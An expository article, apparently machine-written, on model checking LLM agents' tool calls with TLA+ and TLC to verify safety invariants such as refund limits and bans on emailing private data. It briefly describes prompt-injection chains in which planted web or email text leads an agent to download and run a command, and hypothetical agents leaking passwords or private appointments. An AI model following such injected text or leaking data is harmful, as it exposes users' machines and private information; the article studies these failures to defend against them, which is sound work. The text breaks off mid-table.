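# Model checking the tool calls of LLM agents: enumerating reachable states to verify safety invariants

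## Tool-calling agents and model checkers: the background

Model checking verifies a system by having a computer visit every state that a description of the system can reach and test a rule in each one. Hardware designers and the builders of distributed databases use it to find errors that tests miss. It also suits agents built on large language models (LLMs), because these agents act by calling tools, which are functions that do things like issue a refund, move a calendar entry or share a file. Even if each call is permitted, two calls in the wrong order can produce a result that nobody would have permitted. Once someone has written down what each tool does, a model checker can search for such orders before the agent executes one.

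### The agent loop

Willison (2025) defines an agent in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." As Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains, the developer's software executes the tools at the LLM's request. The software sends the LLM a message and a list of available tools. The LLM replies with a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and supplies its arguments. The software carries out the operation, such as a database query or a file write, and sends the result back with the rest of the conversation. The LLM then either writes another call, which the software handles in the same way, or ends the exchange.

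OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same cycle and lists issuing refunds for a lost order as one thing a tool might do. It also warns that software should be ready for a single reply to contain several calls.

Nobody can reliably predict which tool call an LLM will write next, but the list of tools is finite, and ordinary software carries out each call. That software can refuse a call, and a condition it enforces before a call takes effect is called a guard. However, some tools, including web search, run on Anthropic's servers. The developer's software usually receives these calls only after they have finished, when a guard in the developer's code can no longer stop them.

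### Why the effect of a call depends on earlier calls

Developers describe each tool to the LLM with a schema that gives the tool's name, a short description, and the type of each argument. Suresh Babu and Iyer (2026) point out in *Contract2Tool* that a schema shows how to call a tool but doesn't list what must already be true for the call to make sense, or what will be true afterwards.

The omission matters whenever the tool's programming interface (API) is stateful, meaning that the service behind it keeps records. A call that deletes a calendar entry succeeds the first time and fails when repeated with the same arguments. *From State to Action* (2026) attributes much of the difficulty of long tool-using tasks to the fact that a call's validity depends on a state that changes during the task. An LLM may answer the latest message sensibly and still drop a constraint from several turns earlier.

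*Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), a benchmark for personal assistants, has an unusually clean set of 83 stateful tools, of which 51 read records and 32 create, update or delete them. Every tool is a fixed function of the stored files and the call's arguments. Completed writes carry over into later sessions, and rejected calls write nothing. Each write tool therefore maps the stored state and some arguments to the next stored state, and a model checker needs tools described in much the same form. Commercial services can be messier, since a reply may get lost or another user may edit the same record between two calls.

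Suresh Babu and Iyer write such rules as contracts. A contract lists the conditions a tool requires and those it produces, along with a risk label and sometimes a cost. The idea comes from STRIPS, a classical method of automated planning. In their experiment, LLMs inferred contracts for 100 synthetic tools from documentation and logs of past calls. Other software then used the contracts to show an agent only the tools that suited the current situation. The agent completed 98 per cent of 102 tasks, compared with 99 per cent when it used the correct contracts.

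That is encouraging for anyone who would rather not write tool descriptions by hand. But the score measures whether the agent completes its task, so a contract could omit a dangerous side effect and still score well. The contracts also have no field for what a call removes, such as a permission it revokes or a file it deletes, and safety rules often depend on those changes.

### States, steps and reachability

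Suppose an agent manages one shared folder and has four tools. `open_link` lets anyone with the address read the folder, and `close_link` undoes that. `add_payroll` puts the payroll file in the folder, and `remove_payroll` takes it out. Two variables describe the situation: whether the link is open and whether the file is in the folder.

A state is one assignment of values to all the variables. Two variables with two values each make four states. A step is a pair of successive states, and here every step is one tool call.

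| State | Link | Payroll file | Calls that lead out of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (start) | closed | absent | `open_link` to B, `add_payroll` to C |
| B | open | absent | `close_link` to A, `add_payroll` to D |
| C | closed | present | `remove_payroll` to A, `open_link` to D |
| D | open | present | `close_link` to C, `remove_payroll` to B |

Outsiders must never be able to read the payroll file, so D is forbidden. The condition each state must meet is that the link is closed or the file is absent. An invariant is a condition that is true in every reachable state, meaning every state that some sequence of steps leads to from a starting state. The agent can reach D in two calls, so the condition is not yet an invariant. The path from A through B to D is a counterexample, which is a sequence of steps from a starting state to one that breaks the rule.

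A developer might respond by adding a guard that refuses `open_link` while the payroll file is in the folder. This removes the step from C to D, but the agent can still reach D by opening the link first and then adding the file. A second guard, which refuses `add_payroll` while the link is open, removes that route too. D still exists as a combination of values, but no sequence of calls now leads from A to D, so the condition has become an invariant.

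### The same system in TLA+

TLA+ is a language for describing systems as states and steps, and TLC is the model checker that engineers most often use with it. The language looks more like mathematics than like a program. Lamport, in *A High-Level View of TLA+*, explains that a description has two parts: an initial condition, which gives the possible starting states, and a next-state relation, which gives the possible steps. By custom they bear the names Init and Next. The rule to check is a further formula. With only the first guard in place, the core of the folder model is short:

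```
VARIABLES linkOpen, payroll

Init == linkOpen = FALSE /\ payroll = FALSE

OpenLink      == ~linkOpen /\ ~payroll /\ linkOpen' = TRUE /\ UNCHANGED payroll
CloseLink     == linkOpen /\ linkOpen' = FALSE /\ UNCHANGED payroll
AddPayroll    == ~payroll /\ payroll' = TRUE /\ UNCHANGED linkOpen
RemovePayroll == payroll /\ payroll' = FALSE /\ UNCHANGED linkOpen

Next == OpenLink \/ CloseLink \/ AddPayroll \/ RemovePayroll

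Inv == ~(linkOpen /\ payroll)
```

The double equals sign defines a name, `/\` means "and", `\/` means "or", and `~` means "not". A prime mark after a variable stands for its value in the next state. `OpenLink` therefore means that the link is closed and the payroll file is absent now, the link is open in the next state, and nothing else changes. The specification does not include the LLM. `Next` allows any of the four calls whenever that call's conditions hold, and does not specify which one happens.

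Given this text, TLC finds the route that the first guard did not block, `OpenLink` followed by `AddPayroll`. Adding `~linkOpen` to the conditions of `AddPayroll` fixes this, and TLC then finds three reachable states and no violation.

### Safety and liveness

The folder rule is a safety property, which requires that something bad never happens. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, for example that the agent closes every open link. Lamport took both terms from Petri nets, an older notation for concurrent processes, and introduced them to the study of programs in a 1977 paper, *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*.

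Safety and liveness properties take different evidence to disprove. *Model-Checking Safety Properties*, a tutorial chapter on building a checker for TLA+, explains that a finite sequence of states is enough to refute a safety property. Refuting a liveness property takes an infinite run, which in a finite model means a loop. For example, the agent might add and remove the payroll file forever without sharing the folder. No finite part of that run proves that the agent will never share the folder.

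Liveness is also awkward for agents because Next lists the steps that may happen without requiring any of them. To prove that the agent eventually closes the link, a model has to include a fairness condition, an assumption that certain steps won't stay available forever without being taken. Here, the model would have to assume that the LLM eventually asks for the link to be closed, which nothing in the loop guarantees. Safety needs no such assumption. Lamport also observes that, in practice, errors in which a system does something wrong are more common and harder to find than errors in which it fails to act, and that many engineers never bother with fairness.

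If the guards refused every call, no safety rule would be broken, but the folder would never leave state A. A separate check must therefore show that the guarded tools still allow the work, which here means that B and C are still reachable.

### Where TLA+ and TLC came from

Lamport (2024), in *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, traces the language back to 1973, when he began writing algorithms for several processes running at once and found how easily they went wrong. Edward Ashcroft introduced the idea of invariance in 1975, and Lamport's paper two years later used it to prove such algorithms correct. That paper also asserted that any safety property can become an invariant if one adds extra variables to the program. Also in 1977, Amir Pnueli brought temporal logic, a logic of "always" and "eventually", into computer science. Lamport extended it into TLA,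 the temporal logic of actions, in which a single formula describes a whole system:

$$\mathit{Init} \land \Box[\mathit{Next}]_v \land L$$

A specification in the temporal logic of actions (TLA) has the form $Init \land \Box[Next]_v \land L$. The system starts in a state that satisfies $Init$. The box means "always", so every step satisfies $Next$ or leaves the variables $v$ unchanged. $L$ holds any liveness requirements. TLA+, the language for writing these formulas, followed TLA in the early 1990s.

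The model checker TLC grew out of a laborious proof. *Model Checking TLA+ Specifications* (Yu, Manolios and Lamport, 1999) describes two man-years of work on a cache-coherence protocol, the rules by which processors keep their copies of memory in agreement. The work produced 1,900 lines of TLA+ and about 6,000 lines of proof. Most of the proof established invariants, and a program that tested proposed invariants would have helped. Lamport admits in a note on the paper that he warned Yuan Yu that writing one would be impossible. Yu wrote TLC anyway and first tested it in August 1998. TLC found about two dozen errors in the TLA+ specification of the protocol for a new Compaq multiprocessor, two of which were also in the hardware design.

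Engineers at Amazon Web Services have used formal specification and model checking since 2011. In *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods*, Newcombe, Rath, Zhang and colleagues (2015) counted ten large systems on which they had tried TLA+. The company's code contained more than 100 TLA+ models, according to slides from Amazon Web Services (2023). Brooker and Desai (2025), in *Systems Correctness Practices at Amazon Web Services*, report that many engineers struggled with the mathematical style, and that since 2019 the company has developed P, a language that programmers find more familiar, for the same kind of checking.

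### Testing some runs and searching all of them

A test checks the outcome of one run of a system. Someone testing the first folder guard will probably add the payroll file, try to open the link, see the refusal and record a pass. That result is correct for that run, but it doesn't show what happens if the link is opened before the file is added.

Sampling covers a smaller share of the possible runs as runs get longer. Without guards, two calls lead out of every state of the folder, so there are $2^{20}$, or about a million, runs of twenty calls, and infinitely many runs if their length is unlimited. But the search only has to examine four states and eight steps, because what can happen next depends on the current state, not on how the run reached it. For example, any two runs that reach B have the same possible continuations. TLC records the states it has reached and explores each one only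 once.

Amazon's experience supports this on larger systems. Tim Rath, who designed the replication and fault-tolerance mechanisms of the database DynamoDB, had tested them by injecting faults and had written informal proofs before he used TLC. TLC found that the system could lose data, through a sequence of at least 35 steps. Newcombe and colleagues describe another bug that had surfaced only after months of testing, and for which the team had already designed and reviewed a fix. TLC found the bug in seconds, then found that the same problem could still occur by a different route in the model with the fix, much as happened with the folder and its single guard. These are engineers' accounts of their own successes with databases, without a controlled comparison, but in both cases reviewers and testers had already had ample opportunity to find the error.

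TLC's search ignores how likely each run is, so it may report a sequence of calls that an LLM would hardly ever write. Lamport notes that TLA+ cannot even express the claim that 99 per cent of runs end well. Newcombe and colleagues do not accept rarity as a reason to dismiss an error, because people are poor at judging how rare a combination of events is in a service that handles millions of requests per second. Rarity is an even weaker reason for an agent, because text planted in an email can push an LLM towards calls it would seldom write otherwise.

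A passed check proves that every reachable state of the model satisfies the invariant, at the sizes its author chose. These sizes must be limited because an exhaustive search needs a finite number of states. Yu and colleagues, for example, reduce a system of arbitrarily many processors to three, with at most three messages waiting for each. The folder model covers one folder and one file.

The proof is about the model, not the running code. Lamport writes, "No model is a completely accurate description of a real system." Suppose a colleague opens the link by hand in a browser. The model contains no step for this, so the colleague can bring the real folder into state D even though every call by the agent obeyed both guards. If a programmer leaves the second guard out of the deployed software, the check on the model still passes. Engineers who learn about TLA+ usually ask how they can know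 that the code implements the design they have verified, and Newcombe and colleagues answer, "we do not know". They still think the design is worth checking, since coding mistakes are very unlikely to make up for a design mistake. In 2023 Amazon built PObserve, a tool that compares the logs of a running system with the system's description in P and can expose a mismatch in the runs that the logs record.

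## Stating the safety rule so that a search can check it

The rule for the shared folder needed only the current values of two variables. With more tools, the harm often comes from what one call passes to another. *ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) searched 20 popular open-source agent applications, with 998 tools between them, for reproducible security flaws. It confirmed 365 flaws in 19 of the applications, and 302 of these (83 per cent) needed more than one tool. In one typical chain, a user asks for a patch to fix a bug, and the agent searches the web, downloads a result, writes it to a file and runs the file. Each of the four calls is reasonable on its own, but together they turn a stranger's text into a command on the user's machine.

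Wu and colleagues' software starts from tools that can do serious damage, such as running a command, and works backwards to the tools that could pass them input. An LLM then rewrites a prompt until the agent follows the chain five times in a row, and the software plants a malicious input. A search built to find chains will find many of them. All 365 flaws are also injection flaws, in which hostile text ends up as a command, code, a database query, a web address or a page template. For both reasons, the 83 per cent is not the share of all agent failures that involve several tools. But it suggests that reviewing tools one at a time would miss most of the flaws in these applications. When Wu and colleagues switched off the part that finds chains, the software found 63 flaws.

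The rules people write for agents look much simpler. Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, examined the rules for three benchmarks, which cover customer service, an in-car assistant and a medical-records assistant. Ordinary software could enforce 93 of the 126 rules in scope, and only 5 of the 93 needed a record of the order of calls or a way to track data. Most needed a check on a single call, for example that an airline agent isn't cancelling a flight that has already departed. Even these checks depend on sequences, because earlier calls change the records the checks read. A written policy also covers only the dangers its writer thought of.

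Many policies contain nothing a search could check. Of 80 agent safety and security benchmarks that Hong and colleagues reviewed, 49 state no rules and 19 give only goals, such as "If user requests anything unsafe, do not fulfill", without defining "unsafe". A developer has to replace such a goal with a condition on things the model contains, and the replacement usually means something slightly different. One customer-service rule forbids offering compensation unless the user explicitly asks for it. Hong and colleagues suggest blocking the compensation tools until the user's reply is exactly the word "compensation". Software can check that condition, but the tools would stay blocked for a customer who writes "I want my money back".

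### Five kinds of rule

Consider an online shop's agent that can look up, cancel and refund orders, and can also send email. Its rules might include these:

| Kind of rule | Example | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Condition on the current state | Refunds on an order never exceed what the customer paid | $\Box(\mathit{refunded} \le \mathit{paid})$ |
| Order of calls | No refund before the agent has verified the customer's identity | $\neg\mathit{refund}\ \mathsf{W}\ \mathit{verify}$ |
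| Ban after an event | No outside email once the agent has read private data | $\Box(\mathit{read} \Rightarrow \Box\neg\mathit{email})$ |
| Obligation | A refund eventually follows every cancellation | $\Box(\mathit{cancel} \Rightarrow \Diamond\mathit{refund})$ |
| Information flow | Outsiders learn nothing about private data | $\forall r,s:\ \mathit{public}(r)=\mathit{public}(s) \Rightarrow \mathit{seen}(r)=\mathit{seen}(s)$ |

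The first four formulas use linear temporal logic (LTL), which describes a single run as a sequence of moments. The box means "always" and the diamond means "eventually". A name such as $\mathit{refund}$ is true at the moment of that call. The $\mathsf{W}$ stands for "weak until", which means the left side stays true until the right side becomes true, or forever if that never happens. LTL also has a plain "until", written $\mathsf{U}$, which requires the right side to become true at some point. If the second formula used $\mathsf{U}$, a run in which the customer left without proving their identity would count as a violation.

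The refund limit concerns single states, so TLC can check it as written. The next two rules are also safety properties, but they depend on what happened earlier. The obligation is a liveness property and needs a fairness condition.

Developers can avoid this problem for agents whose runs end. *MENTOR* (2026), which describes a system for holding tool-using agents to LTL rules, treats an obligation as something the agent must fulfil before it terminates. In its example, a travel agent must make the requested booking before then. For the shop, let a variable $\mathit{owed}$ become true when the agent cancels an order and false when it issues the refund. The rule is then $\mathit{ended} \Rightarrow \neg\mathit{owed}$, a condition on single states. A run that never ends also satisfies this rule, so the developer should limit the number of calls as well. A guard cannot make the LLM ask for a refund,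 so the surrounding software has to keep the task open until the refund is issued, or issue the refund itself.

### Turning an ordering rule into an invariant

Rules about past calls, such as the ban on outside email, need extra work because the model's current state may not record the calls they depend on. Suppose the state records only the latest call. An agent that reads private data and then looks up an order ends in the same state as one that only looks up an order. An outside email is forbidden in the first case and harmless in the second, so no condition on that state can express the rule.

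A monitor variable supplies the missing memory. It is a variable added to the model to remember just enough of the past to check the rule, and here one bit is enough:

```
VARIABLES last, seenPrivate

Init == last = "none" /\ seenPrivate = FALSE

ReadPrivate  == last' = "read_private"  /\ seenPrivate' = TRUE
LookUpOrder  == last' = "look_up_order" /\ UNCHANGED seenPrivate
EmailOutside == last' = "email_outside" /\ UNCHANGED seenPrivate

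Next == ReadPrivate \/ LookUpOrder \/ EmailOutside

NoLateEmail == ~(last = "email_outside" /\ seenPrivate)
```

The bit `seenPrivate` starts as false, becomes true when the agent reads private data, and never becomes false again. The two histories now end in different states, because the bit is true after one and false after the other. The rule about sequences has become `NoLateEmail`, a condition on one state, which requires that the latest call was not an outside email sent when the bit was already true. An email followed by a private read doesn't break it, since `last` then holds the read.

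TLC would report the route `ReadPrivate`, `EmailOutside`. If the developer adds the guard `~seenPrivate` to `EmailOutside`, the condition becomes an invariant. Adding `seenPrivate` raises the number of reachable states in the unguarded model from four to six, and the guard then removes one. This is the construction behind Lamport's 1977 assertion that extra variables can turn any safety property into an invariant. The monitor variable must only record what has happened, because if adding it accidentally disables a call, the search will miss whatever that call leads to.

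Some rules need more than one bit of memory. *Agents as Software* (Barke and Murali, 2026) lists some twenty kinds of rule for agents, including that an agent must authenticate the corresponding customer before it retrieves an order. If a single bit recorded only that someone had proved their identity, the check would let the agent retrieve Bob's order after authenticating only Alice. The monitor variable therefore has to be a set of verified customers, which has $2^{10}$, or 1,024, possible values for ten customers. A spending limit needs a running total, and a rule that each confirmation code works only once needs a set of used codes.

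A monitor that enforces such a rule has to keep the same memory while the agent runs. In Barke and Murali's example, an agent looks up order 4821, checks the return policy and then tries to refund $127. The monitor blocks the refund because it has recorded that the return hasn't been shipped and that nobody has confirmed its arrival.

### Information flow and labels

Monitor variables don't help with the last row of the table. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a calendar agent whose user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease that conflicts with a work meeting with Bob. The agent moves the meeting and discloses the appointment in its email to the participants.

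Defining that leak exactly requires comparing two runs, $r$ and $s$, that differ only in the private data. In $r$ the appointment is at a clinic, and in $s$ it is with a dentist. If Bob receives different emails because of that difference, information about the appointment has reached him, even if neither email names it. A single run doesn't show whether the email would have been different. The rule is therefore not an invariant of single runs, and a monitor variable can't make it one, because the variable records only its own run. The rule is a property of sets of runs, which is called a hyperproperty.

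A search could explore two copies of the system side by side and compare what outsiders see. In the worst case, this squares the number of states. An LLM may also word two emails differently for reasons unrelated to the private data, so the comparison would need some way to match the LLM's choices across the two copies.

Labels are an approximation that takes less computation. Doshi and colleagues propose a rule in which each piece of data has a confidentiality label, and anything derived from it gets an equal or stricter one. It is hard to tell what an LLM's output derives from, because tool results enter its context and may influence anything it writes later. The cautious approach is to give the whole session the label of the most sensitive data it has accessed. With two levels of sensitivity, that label is the `seenPrivate` bit.

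Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies*, use four sensitivity levels, from public to restricted. A session's level can only rise, and no session at the "confidential" level or above may include a tool that sends data outside. In a test on a catalogue of 32 tools governed by 16 policies, this rule blocked 42.5 per cent of pairs of policies and 60.5 per cent of triples. A stricter mode, which also requires every tool to have clearance for the most sensitive data in the session, blocked 79.2 per cent of pairs and 95.5 per cent of triples.

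Those figures are the shares of combinations that the system blocked. They aren't false-alarm rates, because the evaluation doesn't establish how many of the blocked combinations would have leaked anything. But session labels are bound to over-report. An agent that reads a private calendar and then emails a caterer to order sandwiches breaks the rule, even if the email contains nothing private. Labels on individual fields would allow the order, but they can miss a leak if the LLM paraphrases a private field and the software loses track of the words' source. Even session labels leave a small gap, because an outsider may learn something when the emails stop.

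### Deriving rules from hazards

So far the rules have simply been given. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method of safety engineering used in aviation, is a systematic way to find them. Petzold and von Hanxleden (2024), in *From STPA to Safe Behavior Models*, set out its four steps:

1. Define the losses to prevent and the hazards that lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, meaning who controls what and what feedback comes back.
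3. Find the unsafe control actions, by asking in which contexts each action causes a hazard.
4. Find the scenarios that could lead to those actions.

The third step is easy to apply to agents. A control action is a tool call, and a context is a set of values of the state variables. If call $a$ is hazardous in context $c$, the rule is $\Box(c \Rightarrow \neg a)$, and a guard can enforce it directly.

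*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), which applies STPA to software built on machine learning, uses a checklist for this step, covering the ways an action could go wrong: it could be absent, incorrect, mistimed, in the wrong sequence, prolonged or stopped early. For the shop's refund tool, "absent" could mean that nobody refunds a cancelled order, "incorrect" that the payment goes to the wrong account, and "wrong sequence" that the agent issues a refund before the returned goods arrive. A tool call is brief, so "prolonged" needs some interpretation, but it might prompt someone to consider what happens if the agent repeats the refund.

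Doshi and colleagues adapt the method by listing the people an agent affects and what each of them values, then turning each value into a possible loss. The calendar's owner values privacy and could lose it. The other attendees value timely news and could miss a change. After deciding which losses matter, they arrive at two requirements and make each one precise:

| Requirement | Precise version |
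|---|---|
| Notification emails contain only essential event details, and no private information unless the user authorises it | Event details are private to non-attendees, derived information inherits equal or stricter limits, and no email contains data private to its recipient |
| The agent promptly notifies all other attendees when it updates an event | One email to every attendee directly follows each update |

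The first is an information-flow rule. The second is an obligation that also restricts the order of calls, and a monitor variable that holds a set can check most of it. An update fills the set with the attendees, each email removes one attendee, and any other call made before the set is empty breaks the rule. The set must also be empty when the run ends.

Making the rules precise also exposes a conflict. The agent has to list the calendar's events to find a clash, and the list contains private details. Under a session label, reading this list bans every later email, but the second rule requires an email after each update. Doshi and colleagues suggest hiding unrelated events from the LLM before it writes the email, and they checked a formal model of their design in Alloy, another specification language.

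STPA can produce far too many rules to use. Hong and colleagues ran an automated version with GPT-5 on the medical-records agent and got 5,138 candidates. They sampled 205, merged these into 77, and sampled 20 of those, which became 38 distinct rules after splitting and removing duplicates. They used this process to get a plausible test policy without introducing their own bias, but a hospital would need clinicians to choose the rules.

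A long list also doesn't guarantee that the model can represent every harm. Barke and Murali describe a hypothetical agent with a rule about when it may answer an email. The agent reads the email, leaks a password and then replies as the rule permits. If the model has no event for the leak, the run passes the check. One remedy they mention is to list what the agent may do and treat everything else as a violation.

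### How often LLMs mistranslate rules

Few people who write company policies know temporal logic, so they may want an LLM to translate their rules into it. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4o wrote valid code for 96.1 per cent of a set of planning problems, but that only 24.8 per cent had the right meaning. This result may not carry over to safety rules, which aren't planning problems, or to newer models than GPT-4o.

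Newer models do better on temporal logic. *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (Bayat, Ozay and colleagues, 2026) tested how well five LLMs translated 5,900 English sentences into temporal logic, counting a translation as correct only if it was logically equivalent to the original formula. With a few examples in the prompt, Claude Opus 4.7 got 69 per cent right and GPT-5.5 got 67 per cent. Claude got 48 per cent right on formulas reworded as instructions to a robot.

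These sentences came from randomly generated formulas, some far more complex than any refund policy, and accuracy fell as complexity grew. The benchmark was also flawed, and human reviewers rewrote 29 per cent of the paraphrases, which raised the average score by about ten percentage points. Scores are higher for simple rules. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026), most requirements reached or approached a perfect score within a few attempts. Scores for smaller models vary widely. *LTLGuard* (2026) reports a range from 7 per cent for a small open model on its own to 79 per cent for a larger one with a grammar checker and relevant examples.

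A busy reader could overlook the mistakes that remain. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, LLMs often wrote an if-then in the wrong direction. They also often covered only half of another requirement, which said that only the person who started a call could talk and everyone else could only listen. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) shows GPT-4o dropping an implication from an aerospace requirement.

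Automatic checks on the formula itself catch few translation errors. In *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026), 93.7 per cent of the system's outputs were well formed, and 86.2 per cent were also possible to satisfy and not trivially true. Only 27.8 per cent were correct, so at least 58 per cent of all outputs passed all three checks but were wrong. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) found a similar gap for mathematical statements translated into the proof language Lean, where 87.2 per cent of one agent's translations compiled but only 57.7 per cent were judged faithful.

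Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, combine such checks with an LLM that judges whether the meaning is right. They translated the 88 medical rules that Hong and colleagues had assembled into Cedar, a language for access policies, but did not report how many of the translations were correct. On ordinary tasks, the policies blocked 253 of the 259 runs in which the agent tried to change a record. The rules may forbid those changes without a confirmation, or the translation may be too strict, and we can't tell which from the block rate alone. Cedar has no memory of earlier requests, so the paper leaves the ordering rules to future work.

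Experts make these mistakes too. Petzold and von Hanxleden corrected several published formulas for STPA, including one by Abdulkhaleq and colleagues for an action that comes too late:

$$\Box\big((c \Rightarrow a) \land \neg(c\ \mathsf{U}\ a)\big)$$

The first part requires action $a$ at the moment context $c$ arises. That makes "$c$ until $a$" true immediately, so the second part fails. The formula therefore rejects every run in which the context ever arises, no matter how promptly the agent acts. Their own formula for an action that comes too early would be too permissive for tool calls. It forbids the action only in the last moment before the right context begins, so it would accept an agent that issued a refund and never verified anyone's identity.

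### Why a wrong formula can pass

A model checker compares a model with a formula, but it cannot check whether the formula says what its author meant. If the formula is too strict, the search produces a counterexample, and a reader will probably notice the error. If it is too weak, the search reports no violation, and nobody has a reason to look again. Dantas and colleagues call this false assurance.

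Suppose the shop's developer writes that whenever a refund's status is "issued", the agent has verified the customer, but in the model the refund tool sets the status to "completed". No refund ever has the status "issued", so every reachable state satisfies the rule, and TLC would report success even with no guard. Because the formula is well formed, possible to satisfy and not trivially true, the developer can find the mistake only by comparing the formula with the model.

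A reversed rule can go unnoticed in a similar way. If the developer reverses the order in the email ban, the formula forbids reading private data after sending an outside email. A guard built on the same misreading enforces that formula, so the check passes even though the agent can still read the data and then email it. This is a particular risk when one LLM writes both the guard and the formula.

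Before trusting a formula, the developer can remove the guard and confirm that the search now finds a violation, or use the checker to see whether the if-part is ever true in a reachable state. Neither test would expose the backwards email rule, because removing its guard produces a violation of the wrong rule. To catch that mistake, the developer needs a few short runs that a person has already marked as safe or unsafe, including one that reads private data and then sends an email. For users who can't read logic, Bayat and colleagues' software translates the formula back into English by fixed grammatical rules, and the user must confirm that sentence before anything else happens.

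## Modelling the tools and the agent's choices

The model of an agent has two parts. One describes what each tool call does to the stored records, and the other describes which calls the agent may make, and when. Tools are ordinary software, so a developer can describe them exactly, at least in principle. Nobody can describe an LLM exactly, so the model needs a stand-in for it, and what a passed check proves depends heavily on that stand-in.

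### The refund example

Suppose the shop's agent must never refund the same order twice. Three variables are enough to state and check this. `verified` records whether the customer has proved their identity. For each order `o`, `status[o]` is "open" or "cancelled", and `refunds[o]` counts how many times the shop has refunded it.

The agent has four tools. `Verify` confirms the customer's identity, and `GetOrder` reads an order. `Refund` returns the money if the customer is verified and the order has had no refund. `Cancel` closes an open order for a verified customer and also returns the money. If a call doesn't meet its conditions, the service refuses it and nothing changes.

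```
EXTENDS Naturals
CONSTANT Orders
VARIABLES verified, status, refunds
vars == <<verified, status, refunds>>

Init == /\ verified = FALSE
        /\ status  = [o \in Orders |-> "open"]
        /\ refunds = [o \in Orders |-> 0]

Verify == verified' = TRUE /\ UNCHANGED <<status, refunds>>

GetOrder(o) == UNCHANGED vars

Refund(o) ==
  IF verified /\ refunds[o] = 0
  THEN /\ refunds' = [refunds EXCEPT ![o] = @ + 1]
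       /\ UNCHANGED <<verified, status>>
  ELSE UNCHANGED vars

Cancel(o) ==
  IF verified /\ status[o] = "open"
  THEN /\ status'  = [status EXCEPT ![o] = "cancelled"]
       /\ refunds' = [refunds EXCEPT ![o] = @ + 1]
       /\ UNCHANGED verified
  ELSE UNCHANGED vars

Next == Verify \/ \E o \in Orders : GetOrder(o) \/ Refund(o) \/ Cancel(o)

AtMostOnce == \A o \in Orders : refunds[o] <= 1
```

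`Orders` is a small set of order numbers that the developer picks, such as {1, 2}. `[o \in Orders |-> 0]` gives every order the value 0, and `EXCEPT ![o] = @ + 1` adds one to the entry for `o` and leaves the other entries unchanged. `\A` means "for all" and `\E` means "there is", so the `\E` in `Next` allows each call on any order.

Each guard looks reasonable by itself, but together they let the agent pay a customer twice. The agent can't refund an order it has cancelled, because `refunds[o]` is already 1, but it can cancel an order it has refunded, because `Cancel` checks only the status. Refunding and then cancelling is a short enough sequence to find by eye, so it is a handy test of the different ways of modelling the agent, some of which miss it.

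This model treats a refused call as a step from a state back to itself, whereas the folder model did not include refused calls as steps. Both approaches reach the same states. They would differ if the model recorded the latest call, as the email rule did, because a refused email must not count as a sent one.

`GetOrder` does not change the state, so removing it from the model would not change which states are reachable. In a real conversation, though, its reply influences what the LLM writes next, and the model would need to include `GetOrder` to check a rule about private data.

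In the model, `Verify` always succeeds, because a failed identity check would change nothing and so lead to no new state. All the orders belong to one customer, so the single bit `verified` is enough. Each modelled call also happens in one indivisible step, with no lost replies and nobody else editing the records.

### Grouping argument values into classes

The model allows calls only on the orders in `Orders`, but a real refund tool receives whatever string the LLM writes as the order number. No search can try every string, so the developer groups the possible values into classes and uses one value to represent each class.

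In *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills*, Metere (2026) sorts tool calls into very coarse classes. A skill is a package of instructions and scripts that an agent can load, and each skill declares the capabilities it needs, such as reading files or sending data over a network. Software between the LLM and the tools maps every call to one of those capabilities, or to a single extra symbol that covers everything undeclared. With ten declared capabilities, there are eleven symbols and $11^8$ (about 214 million) possible sequences of eight calls.

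These classes are fine-grained enough to test whether a skill ever uses a capability it didn't declare, but not to test the refund rule. Refunding order 1 and refunding order 2 use the same capability, so the search could not distinguish one refund for each order from two refunds for the same order.

Two values may share a class if replacing one with the other never makes a difference that the model records. Let $\mathit{next}(s, v)$ be the state that follows when the agent calls a tool with value $v$ in state $s$. Then $v$ and $w$ may share a class if

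$$\mathit{next}(s, v) = \mathit{next}(s, w) \quad \text{for every reachable state } s.$$

This includes the case in which the service refuses both calls. For the order number, the condition gives these classes:

| What the LLM writes | Class |
|---|---|
| One of the customer's own orders | A class of its own, because each order has its own refund count |
| An order that doesn't exist, or text that isn't a number | One shared class, because the service refuses all of them |
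| Another customer's order | The same refused class, but only if the service checks who owns the order |

The refused class needs no extra line in the model because a refused call leads to no new state. The last row is the dangerous one because if the developer assumes an ownership check that the service doesn't perform, the model omits a real theft and the search can't find it.

Free text is sometimes easy to group. If `Refund` also took a reason, every possible reason could share one class, provided the service only stores the text. But in the injection flaws that Wu and colleagues confirmed, text that one tool returned became a command in another, so the developer has to make sure that the stored reason can't become a command in the same way.

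Amounts are harder to group into classes. Suppose the tool could refund part of a $100 order. The service accepts any first refund from $1 to $100, but the amount affects what it should do next. After a refund of $10 it should accept another $60, and after a refund of $50 it should refuse. The two first refunds can share a class only if the model drops the running total and lets the service either accept or refuse the second refund. The search then follows both branches, which may cause false alarms but doesn't hide a violation. A model that included only the refusal could hide one. The refund example avoids the problem by always returning the full price.

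Yes-or-no questions are a convenient way to build classes. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) sorts the states of household robots and self-driving cars by questions such as whether the stove is on. With $n$ questions there are at most $2^n$ classes. For tool arguments, most of the questions come from the guards and the rule, because each condition they contain is a yes-or-no question.

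Choosing the level of detail by experiment may produce a useful detector, but good test results don't establish that the values in a class behave alike. *AgentVerify* (2026) sorts an agent's events by category, operation and resource, which gives about 120 states for an agent with 15 tools. The paper chose this level after trying several on five scenarios.

### What can stand in for the LLM

With the tools described, the model still needs something to choose the calls. There are four main options:

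| Agent in the model | Next call | What a pass covers |
|---|---|---|
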